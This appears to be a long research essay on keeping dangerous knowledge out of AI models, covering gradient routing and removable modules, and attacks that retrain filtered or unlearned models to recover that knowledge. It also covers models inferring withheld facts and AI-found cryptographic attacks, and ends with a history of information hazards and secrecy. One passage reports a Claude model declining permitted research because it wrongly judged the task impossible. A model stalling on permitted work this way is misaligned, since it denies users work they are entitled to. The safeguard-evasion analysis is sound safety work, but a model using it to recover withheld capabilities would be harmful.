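Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the total. They added neurons, directed the learning from those stories towards them, and reduced or reversed it in the original neurons of the same layers. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on other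 stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, and still did after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse it got.

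The separation was less clean in a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss on the WMDP team's biology papers by 1.69 nats, but raised it even more, by 1.94, on general educational text. After a short repair and an attempt to relearn the subject from two documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on general text. The difference is real but small, and relearning from two documents is a very weak attack.

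Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the method less disruptive. The earlier version blocked signals partway through the gradient calculation, which also distorted the adjustments to other weights and let some of the learning escape into the general part. The new version calculates every gradient as usual and discards the unwanted adjustments only at the end. Applied to biology, it works like this:

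| Text that arrives | Parts in use | Weights that may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Both | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as something else | General part only | General part only |
| Unlabelled | Both | Both |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights for some of the ordinary text so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

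Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained natural mistakes, and articles on medicine or chemistry could still include biology. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

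The removal was also hard to reverse. To predict biology as well as an unfiltered model, the new model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology, the same as with the stricter filter. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. An attacker would therefore have needed about two thirds as much biology as the entire training set contained (about 137 million tokens, or 3.7% of 3.7 billion). Part of this resistance may have come from the model being slightly weaker overall. The researchers also stopped training a model with the biology-only filter early, so that its general performance was equally poor, and the two models' relearning matched in the later stages.

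### Why unlabelled text can end up in the right place

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as usual. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from such a document may still go into the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They explain that training on labelled text builds features in the reserved part, and these features also help the model predict similar text that has no label. This leaves less error for the general part to correct, so that part is less likely to learn the same thing.

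This is plausible because the training signal shrinks as the model's predictions improve. In a standard language model, the signal for the correct next word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. If the reserved part has already raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training adjusts the general weights much less.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the general part of the model. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part, but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. This is a leakage of about 0.7% of the unlabelled text, compared with 100% by definition for filtering.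 Leakage was lower in larger models, but this model was the largest they tested.

Spanish is unusually easy to confine to a reserved part of a model because it shares few words with English. Virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, so the low leakage rate may not carry over to subjects like it.

Shilov and colleagues also found more direct evidence for absorption. They took a trained model, turned off the routing and measured how strongly different texts pushed on its weights. Spanish text pushed mostly on the reserved weights, even though nothing forced it to. However, both languages pushed about equally on the general weights, which absorption alone doesn't explain. The model had also learned from perfectly labelled text, so this test shows what happens once a reserved part has formed, but not whether one forms properly when labels are missing.

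A comparison by Cloud and colleagues also supports this explanation. They tested an older design called DEMix, in which a separate module handles each subject and only one is in use at a time. Absorption should fail there, because the reserved module can't help with a document that the system has sent to the general one. As expected, deleting the forest module didn't make the model worse at forest stories unless every forest story had a label.

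### Several subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the method to several subjects at once. The team, from the company AE Studio working with Anthropic, calls its version GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that transforms the activations. GRAM adds smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject, so that the output becomes

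output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the input to the block and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. General text trains the core. Text on a sensitive subject passes through the core and the matching module, and always trains the module. For a fifth of the general text, the researchers also turned on a random module, so that the core would work equally well with or without one.

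The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, which filtering would take 16 runs to produce. The published comparisons cover the core alone, each module alone and all four together.

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training after which that model predicted a kind of text equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 0.6 means that the tested model is only as good as the ordinary one was 60% of the way through. The most complete results come from a small model trained on children's stories, where the subjects were topics such as alien encounters:

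| Compute ratio | Other stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Filtered model with add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, while retraining almost completely reversed the effect of the unlearning method. The pattern was similar for the four real subjects in an 800-million-parameter model.

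The last row shows a simpler alternative, in which the developer trains a filtered model, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. With the real subjects, this worked about as well as GRAM, so it's unclear whether GRAM's extra complexity is justified. However, combining the add-ons harmed performance on virology, while turning on all four of GRAM's modules didn't. GRAM also did better when labels were missing. When half the training text had no label, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. This is good evidence that GRAM helps when labels are poor, though Roland and colleagues haven't directly tested whether absorption is the cause.

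### How much the module takes with it

A close match with filtering means less if filtering removed little. At 200 million parameters, the compute ratio on the real subjects that GRAM removed was 0.69. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measure is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so 0.69 corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.4. They found a slowdown of about 30 for document filtering in their largest models.

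This is probably because each sensitive subject supplied only 0.25% of GRAM's training text, so even the ordinary model had learned little that was specific to it. Most of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is general English, which the core keeps. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which would explain why the gap between models with and without a subject widened with size, across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, but the team trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and a change in procedure at 5 billion made GRAM's score on the subject it kept unusually high.

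The larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, partly because the simulated attacker had about half a million tokens per subject regardless of model size. That was 1.3% of the subject's original training text for the 800-million-parameter model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models used nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

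All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer a dangerous question. A worse score could reflect lost vocabulary as well as lost facts, as with Rathi and Radford's medical papers. In Roland and colleagues' examples, deleting a module mainly hurt predictions of technical terms. A test such as WMDP could help distinguish lost vocabulary from lost facts, though Shilov and colleagues thought their models were too small for its results to mean much.

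### Knowledge that won't separate

A developer can assign a document to a module, but the knowledge in it may also be useful for other subjects. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. If a model can work out the dangerous part from ordinary textbooks, confining the weapons documents to a module won't be enough. If the module also takes in the textbooks, deleting it will damage the model's knowledge of biology. Cloud and colleagues say gradient routing may allow a better trade-off, but they don't claim it avoids the trade-off altogether.

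One of GRAM's settings shows the trade-off in numbers. In Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a simplified account of the method, the general weights don't change while the model reads dual-use text. In the tests on real subjects, however, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from about half of that text. They had varied this share in the model trained on children's stories:

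| Share of sensitive text that trains the core | Other stories | Topic kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

When the core learned from all the data, the model improved at both the topics it was meant to keep and those it was meant to lose. Even children's stories about aliens help a model with other stories, and virology must overlap much more with the rest of biology.

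Cybersecurity knowledge is probably even harder to confine. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, while the core's training data included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code. Deleting the module might remove knowledge of those papers, but any skill a large model had picked up from the code would remain. Moving all the code into the module would solve that problem, but then the public version could not program.

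Withholding a single compact fact may not require a module for its whole subject. Roland and colleagues describe a similar method, from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), that isolates large numbers of individual facts, though its experiments used only one model size. This method might suit a short secret better, provided the developer knows which facts to isolate.

Nobody has shown that any of these methods works in a model as large as the ones companies now sell. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant would erode the separation. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

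### Who holds the module

On a developer's own servers, the module can stay in the model, and the developer can turn it on only for approved users. Before an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module, because anyone who has the weights can turn it on by changing an m from 0 to 1. AE Studio's researchers suggest this use, and AE Studio says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited their work as promising for making open-weight models safer.

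Deleting the module from the public copy leaves it in the developer's own copy, so someone who steals the full model also gets the dangerous knowledge in working order. A company that only trains a filtered model has no such copy for anyone to steal.

Publishing the core while reserving the modules for approved users would create a further risk, because if the virology module leaked, anyone who had downloaded the core could add the subject back without any training. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters, which take up about 98 megabytes at 16 bits each. With the virology module on, that model predicted virology papers almost as well as an ordinary model did, with a compute ratio of 0.98.

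## Can a model look up or work out what was withheld?

A leaked module would let people add a subject back to a model without training it, but they may not need one. A user can paste a document into the prompt or let the model search the web. A capable model might also infer a missing fact from related text in its training data, or make the discovery itself. These possibilities limit what filtering and unlearning can achieve, because both methods change only what a model has stored.

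### Reading the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models an "open-book" exam. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP team's biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. With the abstract provided, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

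The exam mostly tested reading comprehension, because the abstracts made the questions trivial. It shows that a filtered model can still read about the missing subject, but not that the model could combine twenty papers into a plan or notice a mistake in one of them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes a harder task, in which models must learn an unfamiliar structure from the prompt and then use it for something new. Leading reasoning models did much better than open-weight ones but still did not fully solve the task.

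O'Brien and colleagues also point out that when a model can search for information, a person could use the same search tool, so the model probably adds little. This argument is convincing when the user already has the right page. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, beginners who had the key paper for a virology exercise did not measurably benefit from also having a model.

It is less convincing when the answer is somewhere in a large literature. The WMDP papers contain about 152 million tokens, or roughly 114 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 7,600 hours, nearly four years of full-time work. A search engine shortens this, but a beginner may not know what to search for or which paper to trust. A model can run many searches and read the results quickly, but a filtered model may also be worse at recognising which result matters. The open-book exam did not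 test this step, because it supplied the right abstract.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles activations, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. But every defence failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training.

A model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage when it runs on the developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use documents in a database and let a filtered model consult it only for trusted users. This would work much like a removable module but wouldn't require a special training method.

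### Why perfect unlearning has the same problem

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even completely removing knowledge from a model can't stop the model from using it when a user supplies it again. In the paper's example, a model knows a cat as an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger completely, but has to leave "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

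In symbols, if M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, the user looks for a piece of text c such that

M′(c + question) ≈ M(question)

for questions on the forbidden subject. No unlearning method can do better than producing a model that never saw the subject, and such a model could still learn the definition from c.

How serious this is depends on the length of c and on who already knows it. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to combine six features, so the definition of a tiger takes at most 6 bits. The model greatly helps someone who has those 6 bits but can't reason about animals. It doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a tiger is, because they can't put the definition in the prompt. If the developer had also removed stripes, size and everything else about large animals, c would have to be much longer, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

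Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. They acknowledge that filtering has limits too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can divide a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Filtering also works only on a developer's own servers, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filter.

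### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Even if a developer deletes every statement of a fact, other documents may contain indirect evidence of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can put such evidence together, using city locations as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by random numbers. In one example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the unnamed place it was paired with. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

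City 50337 was Paris. When the researchers asked the trained models which city a number stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five hidden cities. The prompt contained no distances and the models wrote out no reasoning, so they must have worked out the location during training and stored it. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food is common in a hidden city, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

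In another task, with much weaker evidence, the researchers trained models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities the models gave afterwards, the researchers could tell which coin each model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5, and in all eight with the stronger GPT-4. No single flip reveals which coin it came from, so inspecting documents one at a time would give no reason to filter any of them out.

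However, the city experiment gave the models far more evidence than they needed. Three exact distances are normally enough to locate a place, but the models had about 5,000 examples for each one, all on the same narrow subject. Filtered training data would probably contain far fewer hints, worded in different ways and scattered among millions of unrelated documents.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on. This is only a hint that the ability improves with scale, because the two models may differ in more than size.

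Later studies extended the finding to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about new examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained only to make risky choices could then describe themselves as risky.

### Facts that a model knows but doesn't connect

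Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on invented people and found that the models were bad at joining two facts without writing anything down. The models were 97% accurate on single facts, such as who someone's closest friend was or when that friend was born, but they failed when asked directly for the closest friend's birthday. Adding examples of joined facts to pretraining helped the models answer new questions about the people in those examples, but not about anyone else.

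Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same with a standard transformer, the usual design for language models. The transformer answered almost no two-step questions when the entity linking the two facts had appeared in no two-step training example. Two versions of a design they built for such questions answered them almost perfectly, but only when trained on the answers alone. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still recalled both facts.

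Scale has helped only a little so far. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports that the ability barely emerged in the largest models tested, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. Even those models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

These results seem to conflict with the result for the question about local food, which also takes two steps, from the city to its country and from the country to its food. The likely explanation is that ordinary text often mentions countries together with their cities and food, so GPT-3.5 had already been trained on many such connections for France before the experiment.

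This weakness is not a reliable safeguard, because the tests don't let the models reason in writing. A model that can write down the friend's name can then recall the birthday as a separate fact. If each recall is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps succeed about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97). A user can also ask the two questions separately. Longer chains are less reliable. Without checking its work along the way, a model would get twenty such steps all right only about 54% of the time.

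The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained provide some evidence about real scientific facts. They were trained on a great deal of ordinary biology but did no better than chance on the version of WMDP that scores each answer separately. If the remaining text implied the missing facts, the models did not work them out. But they had only 6.9 billion parameters, answered without written reasoning, and would have learned little about the subject even without the filter. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a leading reasoning model from 2026.

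### Results that no training text contained

A filter can't remove a result that nobody has written down. In 2026, AI models produced several such results in cryptography, the mathematics used to protect data and verify who sent it.

The clearest example is HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

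For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the result was published, according to The Hacker News (2026).

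The model had access to published research and mathematical software, and earlier work had already shown what kind of discovery would make an attack possible. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. This makes the achievement less impressive, but it also makes filtering harder, because a developer would have to remove those ordinary tools to prevent the attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that another team used GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme with a different mathematical approach, so the ability isn't unique to one model.

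In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack does not affect the full cipher. At first, the model declined to look for an improvement because it thought none was possible. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. The model then set up a more ambitious search. A model's mistaken belief that a task is impossible is therefore a poor safeguard, at least when the user knows enough to insist.

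In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards for resisting quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the results came from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a quantum method for attacking the kind of mathematics behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

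The new method does not break the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the method needs vastly more computation against them than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few.

A method can be a theoretical advance and still be slower in practice, because its advantage may appear only on much larger problems. As an invented example, suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²) steps. When n is 256, the new method is slower, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ steps compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the old one. The new method is faster when n is 4,096, taking 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

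CIRG expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will make it a threat to real systems. The papers also help defenders, because some of the results strengthen the case for a slower type of lattice cryptography with less mathematical structure to exploit. The work is unrelated to other weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) found separately and have not published.

### The argument from general reasoning

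Critics on AI safety forums have turned this possibility into a general objection to filtering. They argue that a model without a dangerous fact may refuse or fail when someone asks for it by name, but the user can instead describe what the thing should do, and a good enough model could work out the answer from ordinary science. Because the model would use the same reasoning that makes it useful for everything else, a developer could prevent this only by making it worse at science or solving problems, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

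The objection depends on the model still knowing enough to determine the missing answer. In mathematics, it often does. HAWK's weakness followed from its public specification, so finding it took work but no further information. Description length doesn't measure that work. A short program that tries every possible attack and tests each one would eventually find the weakness, so K(weakness | specification) is small whether the search takes an hour or a billion years.

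An experimental fact is different because the text may not determine it. Let Y be the result of an experiment, T all the text a model has learned from, and f(T) anything it could work out from that text. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(f(T); Y) ≤ I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. Reasoning can bring out information that the text already contains about the result, but it can't add any. If the text contains none, even a perfect reasoner can only guess. That is why the researchers with nearly 300 AI-written genomes needed a laboratory to find out which ones worked.

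T usually contains some information about the result of a real experiment, so the theorem gives less protection than it may seem to. Later papers cite the result, other groups publish related measurements, and standard methods reflect what earlier scientists learned. Living things also obey known physics, so a good enough simulation could in principle replace some experiments. Current models of biology are far from good enough, as their weak predictions of viral mutations show.

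A model also needs some way to recognise a right answer. If one in a thousand of its guesses is right and a computer can check each guess in a second, finding a right one takes about 17 minutes on average. If each check takes a week in a laboratory and the guesses are tested one at a time, it takes about 19 years. Laboratories can test many guesses at once, but they still need materials, equipment and skilled people.

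Checking is a bottleneck even within cryptography. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a test key. The model found the AES attack in a week, but Anthropic needed two researchers and nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because the attack takes far too much computation to run. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Computer-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

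The objection is therefore strongest for cryptography and much of cybersecurity, where a model can run its own code to see whether an exploit works, even if security papers were filtered out of its training data. In biology and chemistry, reasoning can help someone choose what to try, but it can't replace every test. The objection also gets stronger as models become more capable. Anthropic writes that within a year, language models went from failing against even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. So a filter that works because a model can't yet fill the gaps may not work for its successor.

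For experimental facts, looking them up is a more immediate problem than working them out. If a public paper contains the fact, a model with a search tool may find it there. If nobody has published the fact, it was probably never in the training data for a filter to remove. Filtering is most useful when a fact is public but a beginner wouldn't know where to look or how to recognise it. That protection depends on the filtered model also being bad at finding the right paper, which the open-book exam did not test.

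## Can dangerous information be kept secret once someone knows it?

Filtering a fact out of a model does little good if people can read it in a newspaper. The people who discover a fact usually decide whether it becomes public. Scientists, editors and governments argued about when to publish dangerous findings long before language models existed. They have sometimes delayed the spread of a secret, but stopping it permanently is much harder.

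Dangerous information is hard to keep secret partly because a single person can release it. Suppose 25 people independently discover the same thing, and each has only a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so someone will probably publish it. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), a guide for newcomers to the field, therefore advises people to consult others before acting alone.

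### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", distinguishes several ways harmful information can pass from one person to another. The three most relevant here differ in how compact the information is.

A data hazard consists of specific details, such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint. A bank card's four-digit PIN is an everyday example and takes about 13 bits. Other data hazards are much longer. The genome of phiX174, a harmless virus, takes up to 10,772 bits, and the engineering drawings for a complicated machine could take many millions.

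An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-letter sentence stating such an idea contains about 100 bits. The news that something is possible can take even fewer bits. A successful bomb test gives one bit to someone who thought there was an even chance that a bomb was possible, and three bits to someone who thought the chance was one in eight. This news can be enough to persuade a government to start a project if it already has the physicists and factories.

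An attention hazard arises when someone points out which public information is important. Singling out one of 1,000 published papers takes about 10 bits of information and saves the reader from searching the other 999. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. In an older example from *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, and Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and developed its own.

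Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The nuclear secret

After the Second World War, many people believed that the atomic bomb depended on a secret that would fit on "a few pieces of paper". In 1964, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began testing whether people without that secret could design a bomb. It asked two physicists with new PhDs, later joined by a third, to design one using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, reports that the laboratory expected this "Nth Country Experiment" to last a year, but it took about three. The physicists weren't told that their design would have worked until after their final briefing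 at Livermore.

The managers made the physicists communicate with the supervising committee in writing, to prevent even tiny leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A raised eyebrow can convey one bit of information, which is enough to tell a designer whether to continue with an approach or abandon it.

The physicists already had a more valuable bit of information, which was that a bomb was possible. The wartime scientists had started without knowing this. The physicists could also read nearly two decades of published research in related fields.

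The experiment suggests that by the 1960s, keeping the design secret would have delayed a capable government by a few years at most. It doesn't show that just anyone could have done the work, since all three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the public literature, so leaked information may have helped them.

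Building a weapon also takes much more than a design on paper. The laboratory estimated that the facilities to make the nuclear material would cost $60 million and need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive considers access to this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Secrecy about design therefore can't be the only reason so few countries have them.

Nearly sixty years later, the US Department of Energy still withheld the list of publications the physicists had used, although every item on it was unclassified. This makes sense if the danger comes from knowing which publications to read. Specifying the right 20 documents in a library of 10,000 takes about 205 bits of information, so a short list of unclassified documents can save years of searching.

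### An article delayed by eight months

In 1979, the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine said that all the information was already public. The government argued that some of it wasn't, and that even public facts could become a dangerous secret once someone had put them together.

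In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren sided with the government. He accepted that parts of the article had already appeared in scattered places, but found no correct public account of the whole. Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant facts and guess the rest correctly. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many specialists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He pointed out that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked one elementary idea, and that no nuclear physicist had noticed the mistake for about a year.

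Warren also compared the consequences of being wrong. Wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, which a later court could restore, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to a nuclear war.

The injunction backfired. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped its case after another newspaper published a letter from a member of the public that also revealed the secret. The article appeared in November, about eight months after the first court order.

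It is hard to see what those eight months achieved. Warren had argued that time can be decisive with such weapons, and pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But the small number is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because the industrial requirements he described could also explain it. The case certainly made the article far more famous.

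### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams of virologists submitted papers on how a bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, had already announced his result at a conference. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the press seized on his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

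The US government asked an advisory board on biosecurity whether the journals should print the details. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend leaving out the parts most useful for misuse and giving them only to researchers who needed them. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals agreed, though *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for sharing the missing parts. Flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

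In March 2012, the board reversed its decision and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full, one by a unanimous vote and the other by 12 votes to 6. One member told Holtcamp that no good international system existed for passing the details to those who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the problem to a 1985 policy that left American science with only two options, open publication or classification. Classification was impractical because the researchers had not worked under classified conditions.

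Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other team, thought the board recommended publication because it had come to understand how the findings could help public health. In Butler and Ledford (2012), *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the biologist Richard Ebright, who had opposed the research from the start, gives a more practical explanation. He said that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak: "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified."

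*Nature* published one paper in May and *Science* published the other in June, so the details stayed out of the journals for about half a year. The delay left time for debate, and the government began requiring agencies to review certain risky projects before funding them. This requirement may matter more than the delay, since a result is easiest to keep secret before anyone has produced it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that several other famous disputes over dangerous biology papers also ended in publication.

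### A secret that lasted long enough

Computer security has a more successful tradition, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's developer privately and publishes the details later, usually after a patch is available. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, popularized a 90-day deadline. Without a deadline, a developer might leave the flaw unrepaired indefinitely.

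In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a weakness in the domain name system, which computers use to find websites. Attackers could have used the weakness to send people to fake copies of real sites. Kaminsky told a small group of experts, who met in March and kept it secret while several companies prepared patches. The companies released the patches together on 8 July, having chosen a general repair that did not reveal exactly what was wrong.

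Kaminsky planned to explain the weakness in August, which would have given network operators about a month to install the patches. The details came out after 13 days, when another researcher guessed them in public and a security company that already knew them posted them by mistake. Working attack tools followed within days. Many systems were still unpatched, but the weakness had stayed secret through the months before a patch was available.

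Unlike the bird flu details, Kaminsky's secret had to be shared with only a few people, who could fix the problem themselves, and everyone involved had agreed on when the secrecy would end. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that biological weaknesses are usually much harder to patch. A period of secrecy may therefore end with defenders hardly better prepared than when it began.

### The case for restraint

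Keeping information secret achieves more when few other people know it or will soon discover it, a property some writers call counterfactual rarity. Lewis and colleagues add that it matters who might misuse the information. If the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated governments, publishing an easy discovery adds little risk, because they could probably make it themselves. If many less capable people might misuse it, publishing even an easy discovery may be risky, because most of them would never have made it.

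They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find, and each piece becomes more dangerous as the others become known. K(hazard | background) expresses the same idea. A result can be harmless when it appears and become a compact hazard ten years later, once the rest of the background is public. The hardest piece to find could be a broadly useful new technique or tacit knowledge rather than an experimental result.

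Delay has value even if a secret is certain to come out. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that everyone will be discussing in ten years. If someone publishes it today, the world is exposed for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That is right if 5% is the probability of a catastrophe from this design. If 5% is the design's share of all catastrophic biological risk, as their wording suggests, the increase is much smaller. For example, a total risk of 10% would rise to 10.25%.

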